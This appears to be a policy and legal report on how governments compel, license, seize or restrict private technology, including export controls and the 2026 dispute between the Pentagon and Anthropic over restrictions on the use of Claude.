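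The harder question is whether the order is a taking. If it destroys all the economic value of the secret, a court may find a taking without considering other factors. One judge took this view of a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients for publication, but another judge in the majority thought the rule applied only to land. When the rule doesn't apply, the court weighs how much value the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government took.

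On these tests, an order to publish the weights would very probably be a taking. It is much less clear whether an order to give a safety agency a confidential copy would be one, because the developer could keep selling access. The government's position would be strongest if it had announced in advance that developers must submit their weights to get a licence. It could then argue, as in the last part of *Monsanto*, that the developer had accepted those terms. Hattingh also argues that AI regulation is so new that developers cannot easily claim to have relied on its absence. Some scholars reply to the licence argument that a government cannot make a company give up its property as a condition of getting a licence.

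The government might also pay nothing in an emergency. Musser points out that courts have sometimes allowed this and have given states more freedom when they act to protect public health. If the government did owe compensation, the two sides would still have to value a file that might have cost billions to produce and that a better model could make obsolete within months.

### What the owners could refuse

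| Power | Who decides | What the owner loses | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 1498 | A federal agency | The right to stop the use | Compensation, after suing |
| Aircraft pool | The owners, under threat of condemnation | The right to shut out competitors | A fixed royalty up to a cap |
| Navy pressure on General Electric | The company, at the Navy's request | A foreign sale | Nothing from the government, but control of RCA |
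| Atomic Energy Act | Congress | The patent, or its use in weapons and fuel production | An award from a government board |
| Nationalisation of Power Jets | The minister | The company | A single payment |
| Secrecy order | A defence agency | The right to publish and often to sell | Compensation for proven losses |
| Forced disclosure of a trade secret | Congress, a state or a regulator | Secrecy | Compensation if a court finds a taking |

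Governments normally compensate domestic owners, in sharp contrast to their treatment of enemy owners. However, payment usually comes only after the government has what it wanted, and the owner often has to prove how much it is owed. Very few of these owners could have refused. General Electric came closest, but even then the Navy controlled the stations its transmitters were built for.

Formal ownership made less difference than strategic importance. American Marconi's patents were valid and Fermi's patent was granted in the ordinary way, but neither owner kept control once the government decided the technology mattered to national security. Strategic importance was not the only factor, because Rolls-Royce stayed private even though its jet engines mattered as much to Britain as those of Power Jets. Power Jets was vulnerable because the state paid for almost all its work and it had no other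 business.

A leading AI developer has private investors and many paying customers, so it can bargain harder than Power Jets could. The US government would also usually need the developer's continued cooperation, which gives the government a reason to pay and to prefer a contract or an order to supply over outright seizure. It could issue such an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President require companies to put government orders first.

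## Do allies and licensees keep to export controls and licence terms?

A home state has much less power over technology that its companies have already sent abroad. It can require a government licence before the technology leaves and make the buyer promise not to pass it on. The company can add its own terms about what a foreign licensee may make and whom it may supply. But once a foreign factory has the drawings and the machines, that factory's government largely decides whether those promises are binding. In 1982 several close allies of the United States decided that their companies did not have to keep such promises.

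### The Siberian pipeline

The Soviet Union was building a 3,000-mile pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. It had ordered most of the compressors, which push the gas along, from French, West German, Italian and British companies. All of these companies relied on General Electric's patents for the rotor, a crucial component (Hardt and Gold, *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, 1982).

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law to suppress the Solidarity trade union. President Ronald Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and banned American companies from selling it oil and gas equipment, which stopped General Electric from exporting rotors. But General Electric had licensed its technology to European companies, and one of them, Alsthom-Atlantique in France, had the facilities to make rotors, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). On 18 June 1982 Reagan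 extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies working under American licences, to stop Alsthom from replacing the embargoed parts.

The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the European Union, described how the rule reached licensees in comments it sent to Washington that August. The rule covered foreign products made directly from American technical data if any one of three things was true:

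- The exporter had needed a written assurance from the recipient when the data left the United States.
- The recipient had agreed in its contract to follow US export rules.
- An American company or person had licensed the data or received royalties for it, whenever the data had been exported.

The last condition bound companies that had never agreed to comply with it. Dresser France, the French subsidiary of a Texas company, had licensed its compressor technology from its parent in 1976. Dresser argued that the United States had never before tried to control technology that was already abroad and held by someone who had not agreed to obey later rules. The State Department had already called the legal authority over licensees "murky" and warned that the extension would divide the alliance, in a memo released as the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions*.

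*Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984) sets out the American government's argument that a licence does not transfer ownership. On this argument, the technology stayed under US jurisdiction for as long as the licence lasted, and companies could not limit the government's powers by signing contracts with each other. The European Community replied that goods and technology "do not have any nationality", and that many of the patents were registered in its own member states. It objected even where a European company had agreed to follow US export rules, arguing that governments should not use private contracts as instruments of foreign policy and that a company's promise could not stop its own government from objecting.

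The ownership argument reasonably explains what a licensee owes the licensor, but not why France should let a French company's contract decide French trade policy.

### Orders to disobey

Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 let a minister forbid British firms to comply with foreign trade measures that damaged British interests. On 2 August 1982 the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used it to direct four firms, among them the turbine maker John Brown Engineering, not to comply with the embargo. Britain eventually gave such directions to seven firms. According to Hansard (1982), the opposition spokesman put the jobs at stake at about 3,000, and unemployment in Clydebank, where John Brown operated, was close to 20 percent. Cockfield complained that the United States was still shipping large quantities of grain to the Soviet Union while it expected its allies to bear the cost of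 sanctions.

France ordered Dresser France to deliver the compressors, and on 26 August the freighter *Borodine* left Le Havre for Riga with three of the 21 in the contract. Two hours later the US Commerce Department asked for an order cutting Dresser France off from all American exports, and got it the same day. Twelve days later the department narrowed the order to oil and gas technology. By early October it had penalised five other European firms, including John Brown and AEG-Kanis of West Germany. John Brown had shipped six turbines containing General Electric rotors, while AEG-Kanis got its rotors from a licensee. AEG-Kanis had a contract worth $265 million, and its parent company was close to bankruptcy.

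Dresser said that the French government had compelled it to ship. The American government alleged that Dresser France had encouraged France to issue the order, and pointed out that the head of Dresser's compressor group could have told the subsidiary to obey either government. He chose to disregard the American controls. France may therefore have overridden the American government's wishes but not the company's, since the company had a contract to fulfil and a customer it could otherwise lose.

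Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American firm, tried to obey the embargo by refusing to supply a French buyer with geophones bound for the Soviet Union. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and help locate oil. The buyer sued, and on 17 September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver. The case, reported as *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), depended on whether international law let the United States impose its embargo on a company incorporated in the Netherlands. The court considered and rejected three possible grounds: the company's American ownership, the protection of American security, and the effects of the sale within the United States. Appleton explains that the court would have accepted the second ground only if national security or the state's creditworthiness was at stake.

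An American company owned Sensor, so its ties to the United States were closer than an ordinary licensee's. A Dutch court still would not let Sensor follow American policy, though Sensor was willing to. A licensor could therefore hardly rely on a Dutch court to enforce that policy against an unwilling licensee.

### How the dispute ended

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. He announced in a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982) that the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen controls on strategic goods, and to work towards common policies on export credit. In his *Diary Entry* from four days earlier (Reagan, 1982), he considered the agreement more effective than the sanctions. President François Mitterrand denied that France was part of any such accord, according to NZPA-Reuter's *France remains apart from gasline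 accord*. American judges had twice refused to suspend the penalties on Dresser, but they had not decided whether the United States had authority over Dresser's French subsidiary, and the end of the sanctions meant they no longer had to.

The administration had predicted a delay of up to two years. The pipeline entered service in 1984, which was closer to the forecast of Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, who had told Congress that the embargo alone was unlikely to cause a significant delay.

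Appleton calls the sanctions an "overwhelming failure", which is fair if their purpose was to keep equipment from the pipeline. But the allies defied them over a civilian project that they wanted for themselves, at a time of high unemployment, and after they had signed the contracts. The United States had also based the rule on its foreign policy powers rather than its national security powers, which made the rule easier for the Dutch court to reject. An embargo on a technology that the allies themselves considered dangerous would have had a better chance. The United States did not give up its claims over re-exports, and Britain took up about 20 more cases with Washington between 1983 and early 1986, according to Hansard (1986).

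### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The allies agreed to keep military technology from the Soviet Union and coordinated their export controls through COCOM, a committee in Paris that had 16 members by 1987. COCOM was not based on a treaty and had no inspectors, so each government enforced the common list of controlled goods against its own exporters.

In April 1981 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to sell a Soviet trading organisation four machines for milling ship propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* gives the price as $17.4 million. Each machine could move along nine axes at once, which let it cut the smooth propellers that make submarines quieter. COCOM's rules prohibited the sale, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler, permitted model for civilian use. Kongsberg, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state,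 supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four smaller propeller-milling machines. The sales stayed secret until a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to COCOM at the end of 1985. Japan brought charges only in 1987, after American pressure.

In 1988 a Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, fining the company two million yen (about $16,000) and giving the executives suspended prison sentences. The US Senate had threatened a heavier penalty, voting 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba imports, but the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987) describes how American electronics firms lobbied against the ban because they would lose business too. The law Congress passed in 1988 banned imports of Toshiba Machine's products for three years but mostly spared its parent, which could not sell to the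 federal government for the same period.

The benefit to the Soviet navy is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that American officials first blamed the machines for quieter submarines, then contradicted one another about whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had similar French equipment.

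Japan and Norway had weak enforcement and light penalties, but neither had chosen to defy COCOM the way France defied the pipeline embargo. According to a US government paper in the CIA (1987) archive, both governments acknowledged these weaknesses and strengthened their laws. By then the Soviet Union already had the machines, and nobody could get them back.

### Three copied aircraft technologies

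A buyer that wants more than the machine it bought has to learn how to make another. In three well-known military cases, the copier first had a lawful relationship with the supplier.

| Original and copy | What the supplier agreed to | What the copier took | Time to a copy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce Nene engine; Soviet RD-45 | Sale of finished engines from 1946, reportedly for civilian use only, with no licence to make them | The design, by dismantling and analysing the engines | About two years | None of note; Rolls-Royce failed to collect royalties |
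| Dassault Mirage fighter; Israeli Nesher | Sale of 50 aircraft, which France then embargoed in 1967 | Engine and tooling drawings from a Swiss licensee | About four years from embargo to first deliveries | Prison for the Swiss engineer |
| Sukhoi Su-27 fighter; Chinese J-11B | A licence in the mid-1990s to assemble 200 aircraft, with Russian engines | The airframe design, for a version with Chinese electronics and weapons | About a decade from the licence | Russian protests and a pause in major fighter sales |

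Britain sold the Nene jet engine to the Soviet Union because it needed trade. Stafford Cripps, the minister responsible for trade, supported the sale, having nationalised Power Jets during the war. Soviet engineers had dozens of British engines to study and test, as well as German jet engines and specialists captured in 1945. Their main difficulty was the heat-resistant alloy in the turbine blades, which they could analyse but had to learn to produce. American firms had similar trouble with BASF's secret catalysts, although the Soviets solved their problem much faster. By November 1950, less than four years after any promise about civilian use, MiG-15 fighters with engines derived from the Nene were fighting American aircraft over Korea.

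In the Mirage case, France, the supplier, broke its promise first. It was Israel's main source of combat aircraft, and Israel had ordered the 50 fighters and paid for most of them before President Charles de Gaulle stopped deliveries on the eve of the Six-Day War. The Swiss company Sulzer was building the Mirage's engine under licence for the Swiss air force, and one of its engineers, Alfred Frauenknecht, then sold Israel a large part of the engine drawings. A Swiss court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison in 1971, the year the first Neshers reached Israeli squadrons. Accounts differ on how much Dassault quietly helped, so copying the aircraft from the drawings alone might have taken longer than four years.

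A single employee of a licensee caused the breach of Switzerland's agreement with France. Switzerland had not chosen to break the agreement, and the French government had no way of watching the employee.

China's licence for the Su-27 gave it a working production line with the supplier's engineers on hand, which neither the Soviets nor the Israelis had at first. The Shenyang Aircraft Corporation assembled about 100 of the 200 licensed aircraft from Russian kits, then stopped ordering kits in the mid-2000s. China said the aircraft no longer met its needs. It was already developing the J-11B, which looked almost identical but did not depend on Russian electronics. Russia complained that this broke the licence, and the two governments signed an agreement on intellectual property in military technology in 2008. But Russia needed the business, and in 2015 it sold China 24 of its newer Su-35 fighters.

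The parts that the supplier had kept back took longer to copy. China had been working on its own engine for this class of fighter since the 1980s, but early versions were so unreliable that it kept buying Russian engines for years after copying the airframe. Israel also depended on a foreign engine. The Kfir, its improved version of the Nesher, used one designed by General Electric, and in 1977 the United States used its control over that engine to stop Israel from selling Kfirs to Ecuador.

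The penalties were small compared with the gains. No supplier recovered the technology or stopped production of the copy. Delays hurt the copiers much more than any punishment did, and these delays became shorter as the copier's own industry became more capable.

### Chinese laboratories and chips abroad

The export controls that matter most for AI today cover the chips that train and run models. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, but until recently its rules mainly covered shipments of the hardware itself. A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a company in Beijing, which would send its data and instructions over the internet and receive a trained model back without bringing any chips into China.

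The Chinese magazine Caijing reported in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026) that Chinese companies' rentals of computing power in Southeast Asia were mostly lawful. The exceptions were companies on American blacklists that rented without permission, customers that hid behind shell companies, and anyone who then smuggled the chips into China. Data-centre managers told the magazine that many Chinese developers had settled on training their models abroad and running them at home, which takes less powerful hardware than training. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data-centre capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market.

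In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, was examining how Chinese firms legally rented chips overseas. By early November Moonshot was reportedly looking for chips in Europe as well.

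Some companies may have gone beyond renting. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese customers, on suspicion that it diverted Nvidia chips to China.

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers how advanced chips are used as well as where they are located. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers these chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide, and also when someone later changes what the chips are used for.

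"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one large service among several small buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American-headquartered users. It formally removes an earlier control on exporting AI model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce.

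Much of the earlier activity fell into a gap in the controls more than it breached them. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's statements about the legality of past arrangements "contestable". In May 2026 BIS (2026) had told exporters to seek licences for chips meant for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, but had assured genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules that they could continue existing operations. The record is therefore poor evidence that Malaysia or Thailand breaks its promises, and much better evidence that controlling a machine's location does not control who benefits from it.

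### When controls hold

Like the pipeline embargo, the November rule regulates foreign companies because they use American technology. So far they have mostly complied. Within days of the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in Indonesia (The Information, *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*). Stan (2026) describes Asian operators trying to resell their capacity to American customers (*B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia on about 1 December that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global (*SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026).

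A data centre operator that defies the United States risks losing access to the next generation of chips, and it cannot buy equivalents elsewhere. In 1982, by contrast, some European firms already had General Electric's rotors, and Alsthom could make more. The host governments also had more to lose then, because they wanted the gas as well as the contracts. But three weeks is a short test, and the 90 days for existing data centres had not yet passed. A government that came to see rented computing power as essential to its economy could still do what Britain and France did.

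The home state can also weaken its own controls. In January 2026 the United States moved from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review for some chips sold to China, including Nvidia's H200 (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A Malaysian operator that must now turn away Chinese customers could make the same complaint Cockfield made about American grain.

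These disputes also give a skewed picture, because licensees that keep their promises rarely make the news. COCOM lasted from 1949 to 1994. Its members quarrelled over which goods to control and some of their companies cheated, but Soviet industry still had to develop, steal or smuggle much of what it could otherwise have bought. The Soviet Union remained years behind in computers and chipmaking, partly because of central planning and partly because it is hard to build an industry on equipment obtained secretly and in small numbers.

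The Netherlands is the strongest current example of an ally keeping to export controls. Under American pressure, it has kept ASML, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, from shipping them to China since 2019. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips. They contain parts from many specialised suppliers and need regular servicing, so one stolen machine would not give China a dependable supply of chips. Dutch cooperation has been narrower on less advanced equipment. American senators have proposed forcing the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, which implies that the two countries' own restrictions are looser.

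## How have governments treated AI developers' control of their models since 2025?

In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The military was already using Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for two purposes. Two federal courts have since ruled on what the government did next, and their records describe it in unusual detail.

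### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little control Anthropic kept over these models. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection:

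- Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways.
- Safeguards detect harmful use and can sometimes block it.
- Customers agree to a usage policy.

Claude Gov's safeguards only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which bound the Pentagon only by contract.

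Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". For a long time the Pentagon did not object to these prohibitions. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

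In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Hegseth ordered similar wording into all the department's AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

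The Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it could carry out. Its best evidence that this was a practical problem came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. A military could reasonably object to having to make such a call.

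Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

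The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not monitor or switch off, so it could have broken its agreement by ignoring the two restrictions. Instead it spent months trying to change the contract, probably in part because it also wanted future versions of Claude, which only Anthropic could train.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

President Joe Biden had already applied the Defense Production Act to AI, but only to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that Hegseth was probably threatening to use the much stronger powers in Title I.

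One of these powers lets the government put its orders first. An AI developer would have to answer the government's requests before other customers', using the same model that everyone else uses. Agencies regularly use this power, including for software.

The President can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has seldom used it since, so courts have said little about its limits.

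Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes two demands the government could have made. It could have demanded the existing model without the contractual restrictions, or ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer resisted certain uses.

The demand for the existing model is easier to defend. The government would argue that it wanted the same weights on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the President set those terms. Anthropic would reply that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government was asking for a new product. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government.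 Facts that later came out in court help the government further, because Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract and removing them would not have changed the weights.

A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Act does not clearly require a company to make something it does not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress should have said so plainly if that was its intent. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of agencies that claim very large powers from ambiguous laws, and recently struck down most of President Donald Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. The government could point out that the Act defines "services" to include the development of critical technology, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that this covers retraining Claude.

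The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order this because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion, than under the general procedural statute the FBI relied on. A developer could still object under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts have not settled whether a developer's choices in training are expression, but if they are, an order to remove a model's objections to autonomous weapons would force the company to express values it rejects.

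Retraining would also be harder to enforce, because an official can easily check whether a company has delivered a model, but not whether reluctant engineers have retrained it as well as they could. Britain had a similar problem after it nationalised Power Jets, when Whittle and many of his engineers left.

Refusing an order under the Act is a crime, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a court to suspend the order within days. Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen the supply chain designation instead. When Rozenshtein wrote, Congress had most recently extended the Act to September 2026, so any later order would require another extension.

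The threat did not work on Anthropic, although Brazil's threats to license HIV drugs had helped lower their prices. The drug companies were arguing about money, whereas Anthropic said giving in would "erode the very purpose" of the company.

### The ban and the two designations

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time. About an hour later, Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

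Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252, a 2010 law, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar but broader power. The designations were narrower than the announcement, and neither stopped a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

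Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and complained that one of the company's executives had questioned a contractor about using Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

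Federal agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury removed the models within a week. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

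Other officials still wanted Anthropic's products. The day after the formal designations, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy it.

The Pentagon had alternatives, which made the punishment easier to impose. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of the ban. Competition among developers thus gave the Pentagon other suppliers, roughly as Indian generic manufacturers had done for Brazil. Competition would not help a government that wanted a capability only one company had, and the continuing interest in Mythos suggests that officials knew this.

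### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review designations under the 2018 law. The challenge to the other measures went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. On 26 March, Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier.

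On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

Lin gave final judgment on 27 August, and Anthropic won on nearly every point. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had secret access to models it had already delivered. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 did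 not cover Anthropic. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the government had no good reason to think Anthropic would do so.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority also took seriously the danger that an overly restricted model could shut down during a military operation.

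Anthropic argued that it had no "kill switch" for models already in use. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

The two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought the main cause was Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was the company's refusal to accept a contract term. The courts were reviewing different measures, and each court's explanation is a fairly good fit for the measures it reviewed. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, in an announcement that accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal".

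In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should mean something deliberately deceptive, because it appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, argues instead in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military has to be able to rely on its suppliers. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but one that keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

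Thayer's point justifies ending the contract, and Lin also accepted that the Pentagon could do that. Henderson is more persuasive on whether the law also justifies calling the company a security threat. Every software supplier updates its products, and most impose conditions on their use, so the majority's reading would let the secretary designate almost any of them during a contract dispute.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse expects this because the full court has reversed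 panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Export controls on weights and on access

The Pentagon dispute was over what one customer could do with a model, while the Commerce Department has tried to control which foreigners can have one.

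In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the first American rule on exporting model weights. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any developer was known to have used at the time. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of such a model to most countries, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 close allies. Models with published weights were exempt. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It formally did so in November 2026.

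This rule would have let developers keep their weights but restricted where they could store them. It would also have helped developers keep the weights from foreign competitors, as they already wanted to do. Export controls often align with a developer's interests, but the two conflict when the developer wants to sell abroad and the government objects.

A Commerce Department letter dated 12 June 2026 required licences for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models went offline worldwide, and access began to return on 30 June. A rule about foreign users can easily affect everyone, because a provider that cannot reliably tell which users are foreign can be sure of complying only by blocking all of them.

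The US Commerce Department can require a single company to get an export licence by sending it a letter, without first publishing a rule. It did this to Nvidia in 2022, stopping sales of the company's best chips to China. Such letters normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports of goods, software and technology. Nvidia was shipping physical chips, but it is much less clear that a company exports a model when it lets someone abroad use it over a network (hosted access).

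American regulations define an export mainly as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology to a foreigner inside it. A subscriber in Paris who asks a hosted model a question receives only an answer, not the weights. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also advised cloud companies since 2009 that renting computing power to foreigners is not in itself an export. On this view, the department could control the weights but not ordinary use of the model.

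The department's best reply is that a model's answers can contain controlled technology. If a model can design a weapon component or write software for an attack, a foreign user can obtain the valuable part without receiving the model file. This argument works for particular answers, but it would not justify requiring a licence for every foreign user, since most want help with ordinary work. BIS's chip rule of November 2026 also suggests that the narrower reading of "export" is right, because it restricts computing services for Chinese companies by requiring licences for the chips, which clearly are exports, rather than for the services.

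The letter disrupted the company's business for 18 days, even though the company still had its weights. A government that can do this has much of an owner's practical power over who uses a model, though it does not gain the ability to run the model itself.

China published draft export controls on AI technologies in October 2026. It had already used export controls on software in August 2020, when it added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance then needed Beijing's approval to include the app's algorithm in a sale. Through such controls, the government could stop a Chinese developer from licensing its model to a foreign partner, whereas a compulsory licence overrides an owner's refusal to share its technology.

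### Public ownership and permission to release

Nationalisation would give a government fuller control of models than any of these measures, and American officials and legislators have begun to consider versions of it. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people, but it proposed funding private developers through long-term contracts and did not propose state ownership of their models.

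The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department could ask for the model's weights. It would also have to draw up options for managing AI that exceeds human abilities, including "potential nationalization". Other bills before Congress would also let the government block models.

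The power to block a release is much less intrusive than ownership, and the developer could still use its model internally. But a programme that can ask for model weights may end up holding copies of several companies' best models, which would make it an attractive target for foreign spies.

The main argument for full public ownership is security. A private company may not be able to protect its weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services, and a government can impose vetting and isolation that commercial staff would not accept. Supporters can also argue that elected officials should control a technology with military uses, and that the public should share in profits that depend partly on publicly funded research.

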